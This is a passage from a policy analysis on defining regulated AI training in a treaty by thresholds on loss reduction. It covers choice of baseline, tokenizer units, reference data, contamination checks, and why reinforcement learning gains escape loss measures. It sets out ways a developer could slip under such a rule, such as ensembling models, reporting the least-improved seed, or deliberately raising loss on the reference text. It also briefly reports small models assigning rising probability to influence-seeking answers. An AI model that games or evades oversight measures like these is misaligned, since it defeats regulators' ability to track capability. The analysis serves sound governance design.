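One way to stop the student's run from counting is to measure the reduction from a better baseline than an untrained model. The baseline could be the parent (the model whose weights the process started from), a named existing model, or the frontier (the best model in the world at the time). The next table applies each choice to five invented processes, with d at 0.1. The named model is GPT-5.2, with a loss of 0.888, and the frontier is GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761. The table assumes a 50,000-token vocabulary and the same reference text for every process. Each cell shows whether the process counts as regulated training, with the reduction in brackets.

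| Process | Untrained model | Parent | Named model | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student trains a new model to 4.0 | yes (6.82) | yes (6.82) | no | no |
| Leading laboratory trains a new model to 0.73 | yes (10.09) | yes (10.09) | yes (0.158) | no (0.031) |
| Rival trains a new model to 0.77 | yes (10.05) | yes (10.05) | yes (0.118) | no |
| Small firm trains a downloaded model from 0.95 to 0.83 | yes (9.99) | yes (0.12) | no (0.058) | no |
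| Leading laboratory trains its 0.761 model to 0.70 | yes (10.12) | no (0.061) | yes (0.188) | no (0.061) |

If the baseline is an untrained model, the whole reduction in loss counts. Raising d to about 10 would exempt the student, but the result would then depend on the size of each developer's vocabulary. A model that guesses evenly among 200,000 tokens starts at a loss of 12.2 instead of 10.8, so with d at 10 it would stop being exempt at a loss of 2.2 instead of 0.8.

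Measuring the reduction from the parent model is the natural way to assign responsibility. When one company releases a model with a loss of 0.79 and another trains it further to 0.78, each answers for its own reduction. But the table shows a laboratory taking the world's best model from 0.761 to 0.70 without being covered, and it could do the same again from 0.70. To prevent this, each owner would have to pass on a running total with the weights. Merging models complicates the running total. If two teams each improve a copy of the same model by 0.06 and then average the weights, the merged model might be 0.09 better than the original but only 0.03 better than either parent, so the reduction must be counted from the original.

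The parent baseline does not work for models trained from scratch. The parent of such a model is a set of random weights, so the rule must either cover every new model, including a student's, or exempt new models and let a laboratory avoid regulation by training one.

A frontier baseline would exempt the student, but it would also exempt almost everyone else. A dozen companies could build models nearly as good as the best one without being covered. The baseline also moves whenever somebody improves on it, so a series of small reductions never adds up. No single model in OpenAI's published record lowered the company's best loss by more than 0.073, although the total reduction was 0.254. If d were 0.1 and the baseline were OpenAI's own best loss, nothing the company has disclosed would have counted as training. The parties would also need to know the loss of every secret internal model.

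The named-model column is the most sensible in the table. It exempts students and small firms and covers everyone working near the frontier. Because only the final loss matters, a developer can't avoid the rule by starting afresh, merging models or dividing a run among several companies. However, new runs start far above the trigger of 0.788, so inspectors would have to rely on the developer's forecast to know which ones to watch. If forecasts are off by the 2.5% to 5.2% that Videau and colleagues found, or 0.02 to 0.04 at this level, the duty to register should begin at a forecast of about 0.83. Ordinary companies will also reach 0.788 eventually, and the parties will want to name a newer model. If each year they named the best model the rule had allowed, they would permit the loss to fall by 0.1 a year, more than four times OpenAI's pace between 2022 and early 2026.

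### Counting only below a level

A variation keeps the parent as the starting point but ignores any reduction above an agreed level K. The total becomes

min(L(0), K) − min(L(T), K),

where min means the smaller of the two numbers. It adds up across updates just as the plain total does. With K at 0.9, the student's run counts for nothing and a new model that reaches 0.73 counts for 0.17. If the running total travels with the weights, every model's total is K minus its current loss, so the rule comes into force at 0.8 however the developer got there. It therefore covers much the same models as a named baseline and also records which company made which part of the cut. For a treaty that has to hold somebody responsible, that record is worth the extra paperwork.

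A developer could keep each of several models just above the loss limit and combine them to get below it. Suppose two models give the right token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. Their losses on that token are 0.693 and 1.609, an average of 1.151. A system that averages the two probabilities gives the token 0.35 and has a loss of 1.050. Because the logarithm is concave, averaging probabilities never gives a higher loss than the average of the separate losses, and models that make different mistakes can together have a lower loss than any one of them alone. Combining models this way changes no weights, so the clause as worded would not apply. The parties could close this gap by measuring whatever system the developer runs, but they would then have to inspect more than the weights.

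Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, is harder to deal with. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews a case in which a small model learned from a larger model's detailed explanations. The small model improved on a range of benchmarks by about as much as it would have with ten times its original computation, but the distillation took only about 2.5% of the original amount. The small model could stay well above K throughout. But distillation mostly spreads abilities that some larger model already has, so a level that held back the largest models would still limit what small ones could learn from them.

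### Converting loss into computation

All of these rules treat a cut of 0.05 as the same amount of training wherever it happens below the level. Davidson and colleagues devised a unit that could correct this, the compute-equivalent gain. They wanted to compare techniques that improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a calculator, across benchmarks with different scales. The calculation has four steps:

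1. Measure the performance of a model trained efficiently with C FLOP.
2. Measure its performance with the technique added.
3. Estimate the FLOP, C′, that would have reached the improved performance without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The same method works for loss. The parties agree on a reference curve that relates FLOP to loss, and read off how much computation the loss before and the loss after correspond to. With the corrected DeepMind formula at 20 tokens per weight, the ratio is close to

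((L(0) − E) / (L(T) − E))^5.6.

Halving the part of the loss above the floor E is thus equivalent to using almost 50 times the computation. Lowering the loss from 2.53 to 2.48 is equivalent to using 1.5 times the computation, and lowering it from 1.96 to 1.91 is equivalent to using 12.5 times, as in the earlier table.

If the competition's web text were as hard to predict as DeepMind's data, a loss of 3.28 would convert to about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would correctly put the model far below any limit that a government has considered. The Yale students used less than a third of the 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the difference roughly matches the gain from better methods since 2022.

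Evidence also suggests that converted loss follows ability better than raw loss does. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 17 billion weights at Apple and tested them on twelve benchmarks. Minus the log of a model's accuracy fell as a power of the FLOP used, and the formula needed no floor, because a model can in principle answer every question correctly. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore removes the same share of that quantity, while the fall in loss keeps shrinking. Near the loss floor, a small cut in loss can go with as much new ability as a large cut did earlier.

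The conversion's weakness is uncertainty in the reference curve. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for E. Moving E by that much in either direction, with the exponents unchanged, changes the 12.5 in the example to as little as 7 or as much as 33. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found that the problem is general. For four published sets of training runs, they looked for all the curves that fit the data as well as the one the standard method produces. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest run, the computation needed for a given loss differed between equally good curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Better fitting does not fully solve this. On artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

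The curve also goes out of date. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes how a company would probably calculate a year's gain from better algorithms. It looks up how much computation last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model, say 10²⁶ FLOP, and divides by the 3 × 10²⁵ it used. But some methods help much more in large runs than in small ones. In Davidson's made-up example, one technique gives a gain of 1.1 times at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times at 10²⁵. The conversion therefore depends on the scale of the runs used to draw the reference curve, and keeping the curve accurate at the frontier would require very large training runs with old methods, done only for that purpose. If new methods brought the loss below the curve's fitted floor, the conversion would give no number.

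Developers further complicate the conversion from loss to FLOP by not aiming for the lowest loss per FLOP. The textbook chapter *Scaling Laws* notes that Meta trained its 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per weight, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. That took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. By the corrected formula, an efficiently sized model could have reached the same loss with about 1.3 × 10²³, so the conversion would understate the compute Meta used by a factor of more than five.

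Negotiators could reasonably use the conversion to set d and K, and to revise them every year or two. They should not write it into the definition, because a company accused of a breach could always find an equally good curve under which it had complied.

### How much text the measurement needs

Loss on a finite text is an estimate. A model assigns high probability to most tokens and very low probability to a few, so the loss varies a great deal from one token to the next. If its standard deviation were 2 and an inspector scored the old and new models on separate samples of n tokens each, the measured difference would have a standard error of 2 × √(2/n).

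Scoring both models on the same text is much better, because tokens that are hard for one are usually hard for the other. If the two sets of token losses have a correlation of 0.95, the difference per token has a standard deviation of only 0.63, and the inspector needs a twentieth of the text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such paired comparisons for tests of language models generally and gives a formula for sample size. In its usual form, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ, it is

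n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.63)² / δ².

For a threshold of 0.01, this gives about 31,000 tokens. That assumes independent tokens, but tokens in the same document are correlated, since a model that has learned a subject does better on the whole article. If the differences within a 1,000-token document have a correlation of just 0.02, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + 999 × 0.02, or about 21. The test then needs about 660,000 tokens from 660 documents, or roughly half a million words.

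The standard deviation and the correlations are assumptions that an inspectorate would have to measure, but the problem does arise in research practice. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) compares pairs of models on the same 196,608 tokens, which come from only 96 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Under these assumptions, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.009, which is too large to reliably detect a cut of 0.01.

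Half a million words of text would be enough to distinguish a loss reduction of 0.01 from no reduction. Distinguishing a lawful reduction of 0.0095 from an unlawful one of 0.0105 means detecting a difference of 0.001, which takes a hundred times as much text, or 66 million tokens. This is feasible even for a model with a trillion weights, because scoring that much text takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, as much as an A100 does in five days. A treaty would still need to say whether the remaining uncertainty favours the developer or the inspectors. Counting a reduction only when it exceeds d by two standard errors favours the developer, while counting it whenever it is no more than two standard errors below d favours the inspectors. A registration duty can reasonably favour the inspectors, but a ban with penalties probably can't.

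Chance affects training as well as measurement, so two runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, end at slightly different losses. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) treats a difference between two runs as real only if it is at least about twice the standard deviation that seeds alone produce. The student competition's rules, on the project page *modded nanogpt*, require enough repeated runs to show at the 1% significance level that the average loss is 3.28 or lower. The AI company Prime Intellect describes a similar test for a related contest, to stop entrants from picking lucky seeds.

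A treaty would not need such a test for a finished model, because the rule applies to that model and not to the method that produced it. Seeds do matter for forecasts, and they would allow the reverse of the cheating seen in the contests. A developer near the limit could train several copies with different seeds and show inspectors the one that lowered the loss least, so the rule has to cover every copy.

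## Choosing the reference data

The examples so far have used OpenAI's loss figures as though everyone measured loss on OpenAI's code. Anthropic measures loss on its own code, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply to Pachocki. Anthropic's published curve begins in March 2023 with Claude 1, at a loss of 0.313. OpenAI's strongest internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. These losses are not comparable because they were measured on different code. If they were, Claude 1 would be far better than OpenAI's strongest internal model from more than three years later.

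Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss values are not comparable because the text differs, and Faisal adds that the companies report loss in different units. Both accounts say that readers can compare only the shapes or slopes of the curves, and even slopes need care. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Anthropic's values, which the table sets beside OpenAI's.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
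|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 0.913 (GPT-4) | 0.313 (Claude 1) |
| November 2026, released model | 0.761 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 0.237 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Fall in loss | 0.152 | 0.076 |
| Fall as a share of the starting loss | 17% | 24% |

OpenAI's loss fell by twice as much as Anthropic's, but Anthropic's fell by a larger percentage. Changing the unit multiplies every loss and the slope by the same number, so percentages are safer to compare. But percentages also depend on how much of each text is impossible to predict. An outsider can tell little from the two curves beyond when each one became steeper.

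Letting each company measure loss on its own text would also make the threshold arbitrary. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.088, to 0.225, between Claude 1 and its strongest internal model. If the threshold d were 0.1 on that scale, nothing Anthropic has trained since Claude 1 would count as training.

### Tokens, characters and bytes

Loss calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is a total loss of 100 nats. The first model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, divides the passage into 100 tokens, so the loss is 1.0 nat per token. The second model's tokenizer divides it into 130 tokens, so the loss is 0.77. The second model's per-token loss is lower by 0.23, more than twice the illustrative d, although the two models predict the passage equally well.

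On the day Pachocki's article appeared, Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit. The OpenAI employees who answered him said that adjusting for this is not hard. He agreed that the proposal allows this, but thought that a company seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

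The gap between tokenizers is large. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT*, a blog post by a company that sells a website builder, counts the tokens that several tokenizers make from one 2,888-character file of TypeScript code. The last column below shows the loss per token that an equally skilled model would have with each tokenizer, if its loss were 0.70 with OpenAI's.

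| Tokenizer | Tokens in the file | Loss per token at equal skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 series | 681 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.5 | 718 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 788 | 0.60 |
| Claude, older | 898 | 0.53 |
| Claude, newest | 1,178 | 0.40 |

Anthropic's switch from its older tokenizer to its newest would by itself lower the loss per token by about 0.13 on this file. Under the clause as worded, a change in how a company splits text into tokens would count as regulated training.

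The remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text and not to the model:

loss per byte = loss per token × (tokens in the text ÷ bytes in the text).

If the passage in the example has 450 bytes, both models have a loss of 0.22 nats per byte. Researchers often convert nats into bits by dividing by 0.693, the natural log of 2, as Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) do in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*. If OpenAI's codebase splits into tokens the way Playcode's file does, the internal model's 0.732 nats per token equals 0.173 nats per character, or 0.249 bits. The figure in bits is close to Anthropic's figures, so much of the apparent gap between the companies could come from the difference in units. On the same assumption, a d of 0.1 nats per token becomes 0.024 nats per character.

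One fixed factor per company doesn't work for this conversion, because the ratio between token counts depends on the text. Playcode finds that Claude's newest tokenizer makes 1.73 times as many tokens as OpenAI's on TypeScript but only about 1.4 times as many on English prose. Inspectors therefore have to count the tokens in the reference text itself.

Whether the parties divide the loss by characters or bytes matters little if every model is tested on the same text. In the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character three, so a byte-weighted average gives the Chinese character three times the weight. One advantage of bytes is that they can be counted even for some newer models that have no tokenizer. Cartesia's *From Tokens to Bytes I* describes a network that learns directly from raw bytes and groups them into chunks as it goes. The network matches an open-source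 model with 3 billion weights using a tenth of the computation and data. A rule written in losses per token could not be applied to such a network, because it has no tokens to count.

The rule must also specify how much preceding text a model may use for each prediction, since more context lowers the loss. It should state that length in bytes, because 2,048 tokens cover more text with one tokenizer than with another. It must also specify how the text is formatted. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that a model's loss will rise if the test data is formatted differently from its training data.

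OpenAI changed its tokenizer before GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the company's figures may not correct for the change. The new tokenizer has roughly twice the vocabulary, and larger vocabularies tend to produce fewer, longer tokens. By the same arithmetic, if the figures are uncorrected and the new tokenizer made 3% fewer tokens from OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal 0.877 on the old scale, and the improvement since GPT-4 would be 0.036 instead of 0.009.

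### Code, prose and other text

Even in a common unit, the same training can lower loss a lot on one text and only a little on another. Ord objects to OpenAI's chart for this reason, because recent models have trained with more emphasis on code. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as something laboratories adjust to get better models. If the reference set contained only code, a developer could raise its measured progress by adding code to the mix, or lower it by adding novels.

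How far training lowers a model's loss depends on the reference data. Held and colleagues trained 255 models with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP each, 85 on each of three collections of training data, and measured their loss separately on exam questions from different subjects. For models trained on one collection, a mixture of web pages and machine-written rephrasings, the loss on science and mathematics fell from 2.45 to 1.56 as computation grew a hundredfold. On the humanities it fell from 3.16 to a projected 1.61. For the same increase in training, a drafter would therefore record a reduction of 0.89 using the science and mathematics questions or 1.55 using the humanities questions.

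Their formula for such gaps is a power law. If F is the computation, the ratio of the loss on one text to the loss on another is

G(F) = γ × F^Δβ,

where γ sets the initial gap and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. If Δβ were zero, the ratio would never change and a regulator could convert losses on one text into losses on the other for good. In the humanities example, Δβ works out at about −0.05, so the ratio shrinks by about a tenth with each tenfold increase in computation. It also depends on the training data. Models trained on filtered web pages still had a loss on the humanities 12% higher than on science at 10²⁰ FLOP, whereas models trained on openly licensed text, which includes a lot of academic writing, had closed the gap to within 5%.

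Language variety had a similar effect. Loss fell faster on the English of countries with more English speakers online, with a correlation of at least 0.82 in all three sets of models. Governments negotiating a treaty would probably each want their own language in the reference set, and this result suggests that their choice would affect how much training the rule counts. But the largest of these models was trained with only a millionth of the 10²⁶ FLOP in current American thresholds, and some of the gaps were already closing.

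For larger models, the best evidence comes from Ivanov. To estimate progress at a fixed loss, he needed a measure that did not depend on the choice of text. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion weights, and measured the loss of their base models in a way that does not depend on the tokenizer. He used three mixes of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), each built from three datasets. Models that did well on one mix also did well on the others, while results on single datasets agreed less closely. Ivanov concludes that Ord's objection does not matter much.

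That conclusion is probably right for models whose developers had no reason to care about the measurement. It supports OpenAI's curve less firmly, because a single company's codebase is more like one dataset than a mix. A codebase may also contain code written by the company's own models, which later models in the same family would predict unusually well.

Ivanov's result is a reason for treaty drafters to build the reference set from many sources, with a fixed weight for each. The choice of weights would still affect whether some updates count as training. Suppose an update lowers loss by 0.030 nats per character on code and by 0.010 on prose. With equal weights the reduction is 0.020, which is below the converted threshold of 0.024. If code has three quarters of the weight, the reduction is 0.025 and the update counts as training. Governments could spend a long time negotiating the weights,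 though the close agreement between Ivanov's mixes suggests that few real cases would depend on them.

### Keeping the text out of training

Publishing the reference text lets anyone check a measurement, but it also lets developers train on the text. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen by accident when a developer collects web pages that include the text.

Contamination makes a model look better on an ordinary benchmark, but under a loss-based definition it mostly counts against the developer, because a lower loss is treated as more training. If a model with a loss of 0.80 memorises a seventh of the reference text and has almost no loss on that part, its average loss falls to about 0.69. With d at 0.1, that fall is enough for the clause to cover the company, even though its model is no better than before. An honest developer therefore has a strong reason to keep the reference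 text out of its training data.

A contaminated starting model has the opposite effect. Its loss is too low, so every later reduction looks smaller than it is. If the rule measures reductions from the parent model's loss, a developer could make its training appear to lower loss by less if it trained the parent on the reference text before the official measurement. It could also train a finished model to predict the reference text badly. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most measures, but concedes that deliberately raising it on a known dataset would be trivial. The ease of such manipulation is the main argument for keeping the reference data secret.

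Inspectors with access to the training data can check for contamination by searching it for long strings that also appear in the reference text, say 50 characters in a row. This catches copies but misses translations and close paraphrases. Without that access, they can plant a canary, a random string hidden in a reference document. A model that has never seen a string of 16 random digits can do no better than give each digit a one-in-ten chance, for a total loss of about 37 nats. If the model's loss on the string is only 5 nats, the document was almost certainly in its training data. A high loss is only weak evidence that the document was absent, because models seldom memorise something they have seen once.

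Inspectors can also split a collection of documents at random into two halves and release only one. A clean model, meaning one that has not trained on the released half, should have about the same loss on both. If loss varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.3 and each half has 1,000 documents, the difference in average loss has a standard error of about 0.013, so a gap above 0.027 would be suspicious. Testing a known clean model on the same halves would show how much of the gap comes from one half being easier.

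Ivanov avoided the problem by using only text written after the knowledge cutoff (the date a model's training data ends) of every model he tested. That works well for existing models, but the next generation will train on web pages from the same months, so a set collected this way starts to become less useful as soon as someone begins a new training run.

Copyright also makes reference data hard to publish. Ivanov published his code but not the text he collected, and warns that running the collection scripts again may not yield identical data. A treaty body that wanted to publish its set would have to buy licences or choose text that anyone may copy, and every developer can train on such text without legal risk.

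A secret set avoids the copyright problem but needs a keeper whom all parties trust. It would also need to be replaced regularly, because each measurement exposes the text to more people and machines, and because programming languages and the subjects people write about change. Commissioned writing and private archives are better sources than web pages, which developers may already have collected.

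### Replacing the set without losing the count

Replacing the reference data makes it hard to keep a running total of how far training has lowered a model's loss. The same model may have a loss of 0.80 on the old set and 0.96 on the new one simply because the new text is harder to predict, so there is no obvious way to measure a reduction that spans the change.

Statisticians who maintain price indices face the same problem when they change the basket of goods, and solve it by pricing both baskets in one period. Here the inspectors would score several models on both sets before retiring the old one. Suppose they get these results:

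| Model | Loss on the old set | Loss on the new set |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Y | 0.85 | 1.03 |
| Z | 0.80 | 0.96 |

A loss reduction of 0.05 on the old set corresponds to 0.07 on the new one, so dividing a reduction on the new set by 1.4 converts it to the old scale. If a developer then improves model Z from 0.96 to 0.89 on the new set, the reduction of 0.07 converts to 0.05. Adding this to the earlier reduction of 0.10 gives a total of 0.15 since model X. Adding the raw reductions would give 0.17, and the excess would grow each time a harder text replaced the reference set.

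Real models would not fall on such a neat line. The conversion would be more accurate if the old and new sets were broad mixes made with the same recipe, because Ivanov's mixes agreed better than his single datasets. Errors would still accumulate with each replacement. If the parties are replacing a set because it leaked, they must also exclude from the comparison any model that might have trained on it.

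Open-weight models make good links because inspectors can download and run them without the developer's permission. But the best of them are weaker than the strongest private models, so the conversion would have to extrapolate beyond the losses it was fitted to.

A rule that measures the drop in loss relative to a named existing model (the baseline) doesn't need the conversion. At each inspection, the keeper opens a fresh reference set and scores both the baseline and the new model on it. Nobody needs the old set again, so the keeper can discard any set that leaks. If the baseline is an open-weight model, the inspectors can keep their own copy.

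The weakness of this method is that the baseline becomes outdated. A model whose training data ends in 2025 is bad at predicting text about people and software that became prominent in 2027. Suppose its loss on new text rises by 0.01 a year for this reason alone. After five years, this increase would account for half of a d of 0.1. The parties could limit the effect by favouring reference text that goes out of date slowly, such as mathematics, or by naming a newer baseline every few years.

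### Models that predict no text

Like a network that steers a car, some other systems have no loss on text. Many image generators are trained by diffusion, which means learning to remove random noise that a developer has added to pictures. Their training minimises the squared error of the predicted noise, which is a different quantity from the average log probability of a token. Some protein models predict a sequence one unit at a time, but from an alphabet of 20 amino acids, so random guessing gives a loss of about 3.0, compared with 11 for text. A robot controller may output continuous quantities such as joint angles. Its loss then depends on the unit of measurement, and changing from radians to degrees adds about 4 nats to the loss on each predicted angle.

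Loss is also hard to measure for some text models. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan lists text diffusion among the training objectives other than cross-entropy. A text diffusion model refines a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it from left to right, and researchers can usually calculate only an upper bound on its loss. Inspectors using that bound would rate the model as worse than it is, and would undercount its training if they compared it with an ordinary baseline.

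A treaty could set a separate reference set and a separate d for each kind of model. Loss reductions are meaningful within one kind. For instance, switching from radians to degrees adds 4 nats to the loss both before and after training, so the reduction is unchanged. But a reduction of 0.1 on protein sequences has no known equivalent on text. Choosing a sensible threshold for each kind would require a record of which abilities appeared at which loss, like the one OpenAI published for its own models. Until somebody compiles such records, a limit on FLOP is more practical for the kinds of model that lack one.

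Some systems work only partly with text. A model that handles both text and pictures still has a loss on text, and so does a robot controller built from a language model. But fine-tuning the controller on robot data may well raise its loss on text. The clause would then count none of that fine-tuning as training, even though the system has learned to act in the physical world.

### Text about dangerous subjects

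Most of a general reference set has nothing to do with danger. Suppose 1% of it concerns virology and a developer fine-tunes a model on virology papers until its loss on that portion falls by 0.5 per token. The average loss over the whole set falls by only 0.005, a twentieth of d, although the loss on the virology text falls by five times d. A set drawn from hazardous subjects, such as work on dangerous viruses or software for breaking into computers, would therefore track risk more closely. Developers who remove such material from their training data would also get credit for doing so, because their models would keep a high loss on it.

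Held and colleagues also found signs that a general average hides important differences. They measured the probability their models gave to answers expressing behaviours that Anthropic researchers associate with risk from advanced AI, such as seeking influence or self-replication. As computation grew, answers related to capability and influence became more likely, while those related to adversarial behaviour did not. This is weak evidence about danger, because the test measures how small models answer questions, not what they can do. But it shows that the probabilities of different kinds of risk-related text need not change together.

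A good hazardous set would be a curated collection of the most dangerous writing available. Inspectors from several governments, and perhaps developers, would handle it. A leak could help an attacker directly and would also put the material into the training data of future models.

Drafters could instead use related text, such as university microbiology or published work on defending computer networks. This text would be safe to circulate, but a model's loss on it would be a less accurate measure of the model's dangerous capabilities, especially if the developer had filtered only the hazardous text out of the training data. A secure laboratory could find out how much less accurate by measuring the loss of existing models on both kinds of text.

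## Reinforcement learning and other gains that loss does not show

Loss measures only how well a model predicts the reference text, however carefully the parties choose that text. Developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, which trains a model to succeed at tasks. A model can become far better at mathematics or programming this way while its loss hardly changes, and this would count as little or no training under the illustrative clause.

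### How a model learns from rewards

In pretraining, the right answer is always the token that came next in the text. RL has no such text to compare with, so one round of it goes as follows:

1. The model receives a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and writes several attempts. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
2. A grader scores every attempt. For a program, the grader might run some tests and give 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. For an essay, the grader might be another model.
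3. For each attempt, an algorithm works out which change to the weights would make that attempt more likely. It multiplies the change by the attempt's score and averages the results.
4. The algorithm moves the weights a small step in the averaged direction. The developer then throws the attempts away and begins the next round with new ones.

The quantity that RL tries to raise is the expected reward, as OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a page of the company's introductory course on RL, sets out. If π(y) is the probability that the model writes attempt y, and R(y) is the score for that attempt, the expected reward is

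J = sum over all possible attempts of π(y) × R(y).

A model that answers a question in one of three ways, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 0, 1 and 0.5, has an expected reward of 0.4. Nobody can list every possible answer to a real task, but a developer doesn't need to, because the direction in which J rises fastest is

gradient of J = average over the model's own attempts of R(y) × gradient of ln π(y).

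Steps 1 to 3 estimate this average from a sample. Many methods replace the raw score with the advantage, which is the score minus what the model usually gets on that task. *REINFORCE*, a tutorial on RL for language models, explains that the advantage is positive when an attempt does better than expected. Training therefore makes an attempt that scores 0.6 more likely if the model usually scores 0.4, and less likely if it usually scores 0.8.

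### Why the "loss" in RL is no substitute

Software for training neural networks expects a loss to minimise. Programmers satisfy it with a stand-in, usually called a surrogate:

surrogate = −(1/n) × [R(y₁) ln π(y₁) + … + R(yₙ) ln π(yₙ)].

OpenAI's *Extra Material*, another page of the course, warns against treating the surrogate as ordinary loss, even though it looks like cross-entropy loss with a weight on each attempt and RL code often labels it "loss". Ordinary loss uses fixed data, whereas the surrogate uses attempts that the latest version of the model has just written. The surrogate's value also has no steady relation to the expected reward, even on average. Adding a fall in the surrogate to a fall in ordinary loss would therefore be misleading.

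If a question has one right answer, which scores 1, and one wrong answer, which scores 0, the model's expected reward is its chance of answering correctly. The table gives the average value of the surrogate as the model improves, first with raw scores and then with advantages.

| Chance of the right answer | Surrogate, raw scores | Surrogate, advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.230 | 0.198 |
| 0.37 | 0.368 | 0.124 |
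| 0.73 | 0.230 | −0.196 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | −0.045 |

When the surrogate loss uses raw scores, it has the same value for a model that is right 10% of the time as for one that is right 73% of the time. When it uses advantages, it falls and then rises as the model improves. Both versions push the weights in the same direction on average, so two companies could run equivalent training and report quite different losses.

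The surrogate can also fall while the model gets worse. Suppose a batch contains a wrong answer that the grader scored −1. The algorithm can lower the surrogate without limit by pushing that answer's probability towards zero, even if the probability moves to wrong answers outside the batch. OpenAI says that a model pushed far in this way on one batch usually performs badly, and tells students to watch only the average reward.

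The average reward measures progress only on one set of tasks under one grader. Awarding 100 points for a success instead of 1 multiplies the gain by 100 without changing what the model learns. Even if every task is scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, adding up gains on different tasks makes little sense. Suppose RL raises a model's success rate on school arithmetic from 20% to 70%, and on research mathematics from 1% to 3%. The first gain is 25 times the second, though the second may matter far more. If the developer replaces tasks once the model has mastered them, the average reward may stay near 50% throughout a long run even as the model improves.

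### Equal loss, different scores

The clearest published evidence of gains that loss does not show comes from Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, which compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the research group, Anthropic adapted the group's code and added its own tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The scores below come from 机器之心, and each company's losses are on its own scale.

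| Model | Loss of the base model | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002, a fiftieth of the illustrative d. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale of the public index by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, 150. Anthropic's scores are not strictly comparable with the public ones, but the two agree fairly well here. Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1.

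The mismatch between score and loss continued in 2026. Between June and August, Anthropic moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, which scored 4.7 points higher but had a loss only 0.002 lower. Fable 5.2 improved on Fable 5.1 by a similar 4.8 points, but its loss was 0.011 lower. An internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5, released in September (0.238 against 0.243), but also a lower score (175.8 against 177.4).

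All these losses are for base models. Kaplan writes that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage, so the table shows how much ability developers added after they measured loss. It does not show how RL affected the loss, because neither company's series includes a loss measured after RL.

Loss on ordinary text probably often stays flat or rises during RL, because RL alone lacks the continual correction against real text that pretraining provides. A model that learns to write tidy, careful answers will give less probability to the unusual choices human writers make. Suppose that for one token in 50 its probability falls from 0.10 to 0.02. Its average loss then rises by 0.032, more than a year's improvement at OpenAI's pace before 2026. An inspector who measured only the finished model would conclude that training had made it worse. Loss can also fall a little if the reference text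 resembles the RL tasks, as worked solutions in mathematics might.

Faisal quotes Kaplan, who reads the figures as showing that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper one. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 illustrate the lower bound. Both are chat models that answer without long reasoning, and the one with the lower loss scores ten points higher. The scores of o1 and o3 show how far RL can raise a model above that level even when its loss is no lower.

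The bound holds only under ordinary conditions. A raw base model may score badly on any test that requires it to follow instructions, and a model that has memorised the reference text has a low loss without the matching ability. Otherwise, a large, genuine fall in loss is fairly good evidence that a developer has made a more capable model, but the absence of a fall is hardly evidence either way. Regulators can therefore use loss much more safely to bring a model under regulation than to exempt one.

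### How fast ability grows at a fixed loss

Kaplan's examples are striking cases chosen to make a point. Ivanov's regression, mentioned earlier for its finding that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, gives an average over 19 open-weight reasoning models. It fits a formula of the form

ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date,

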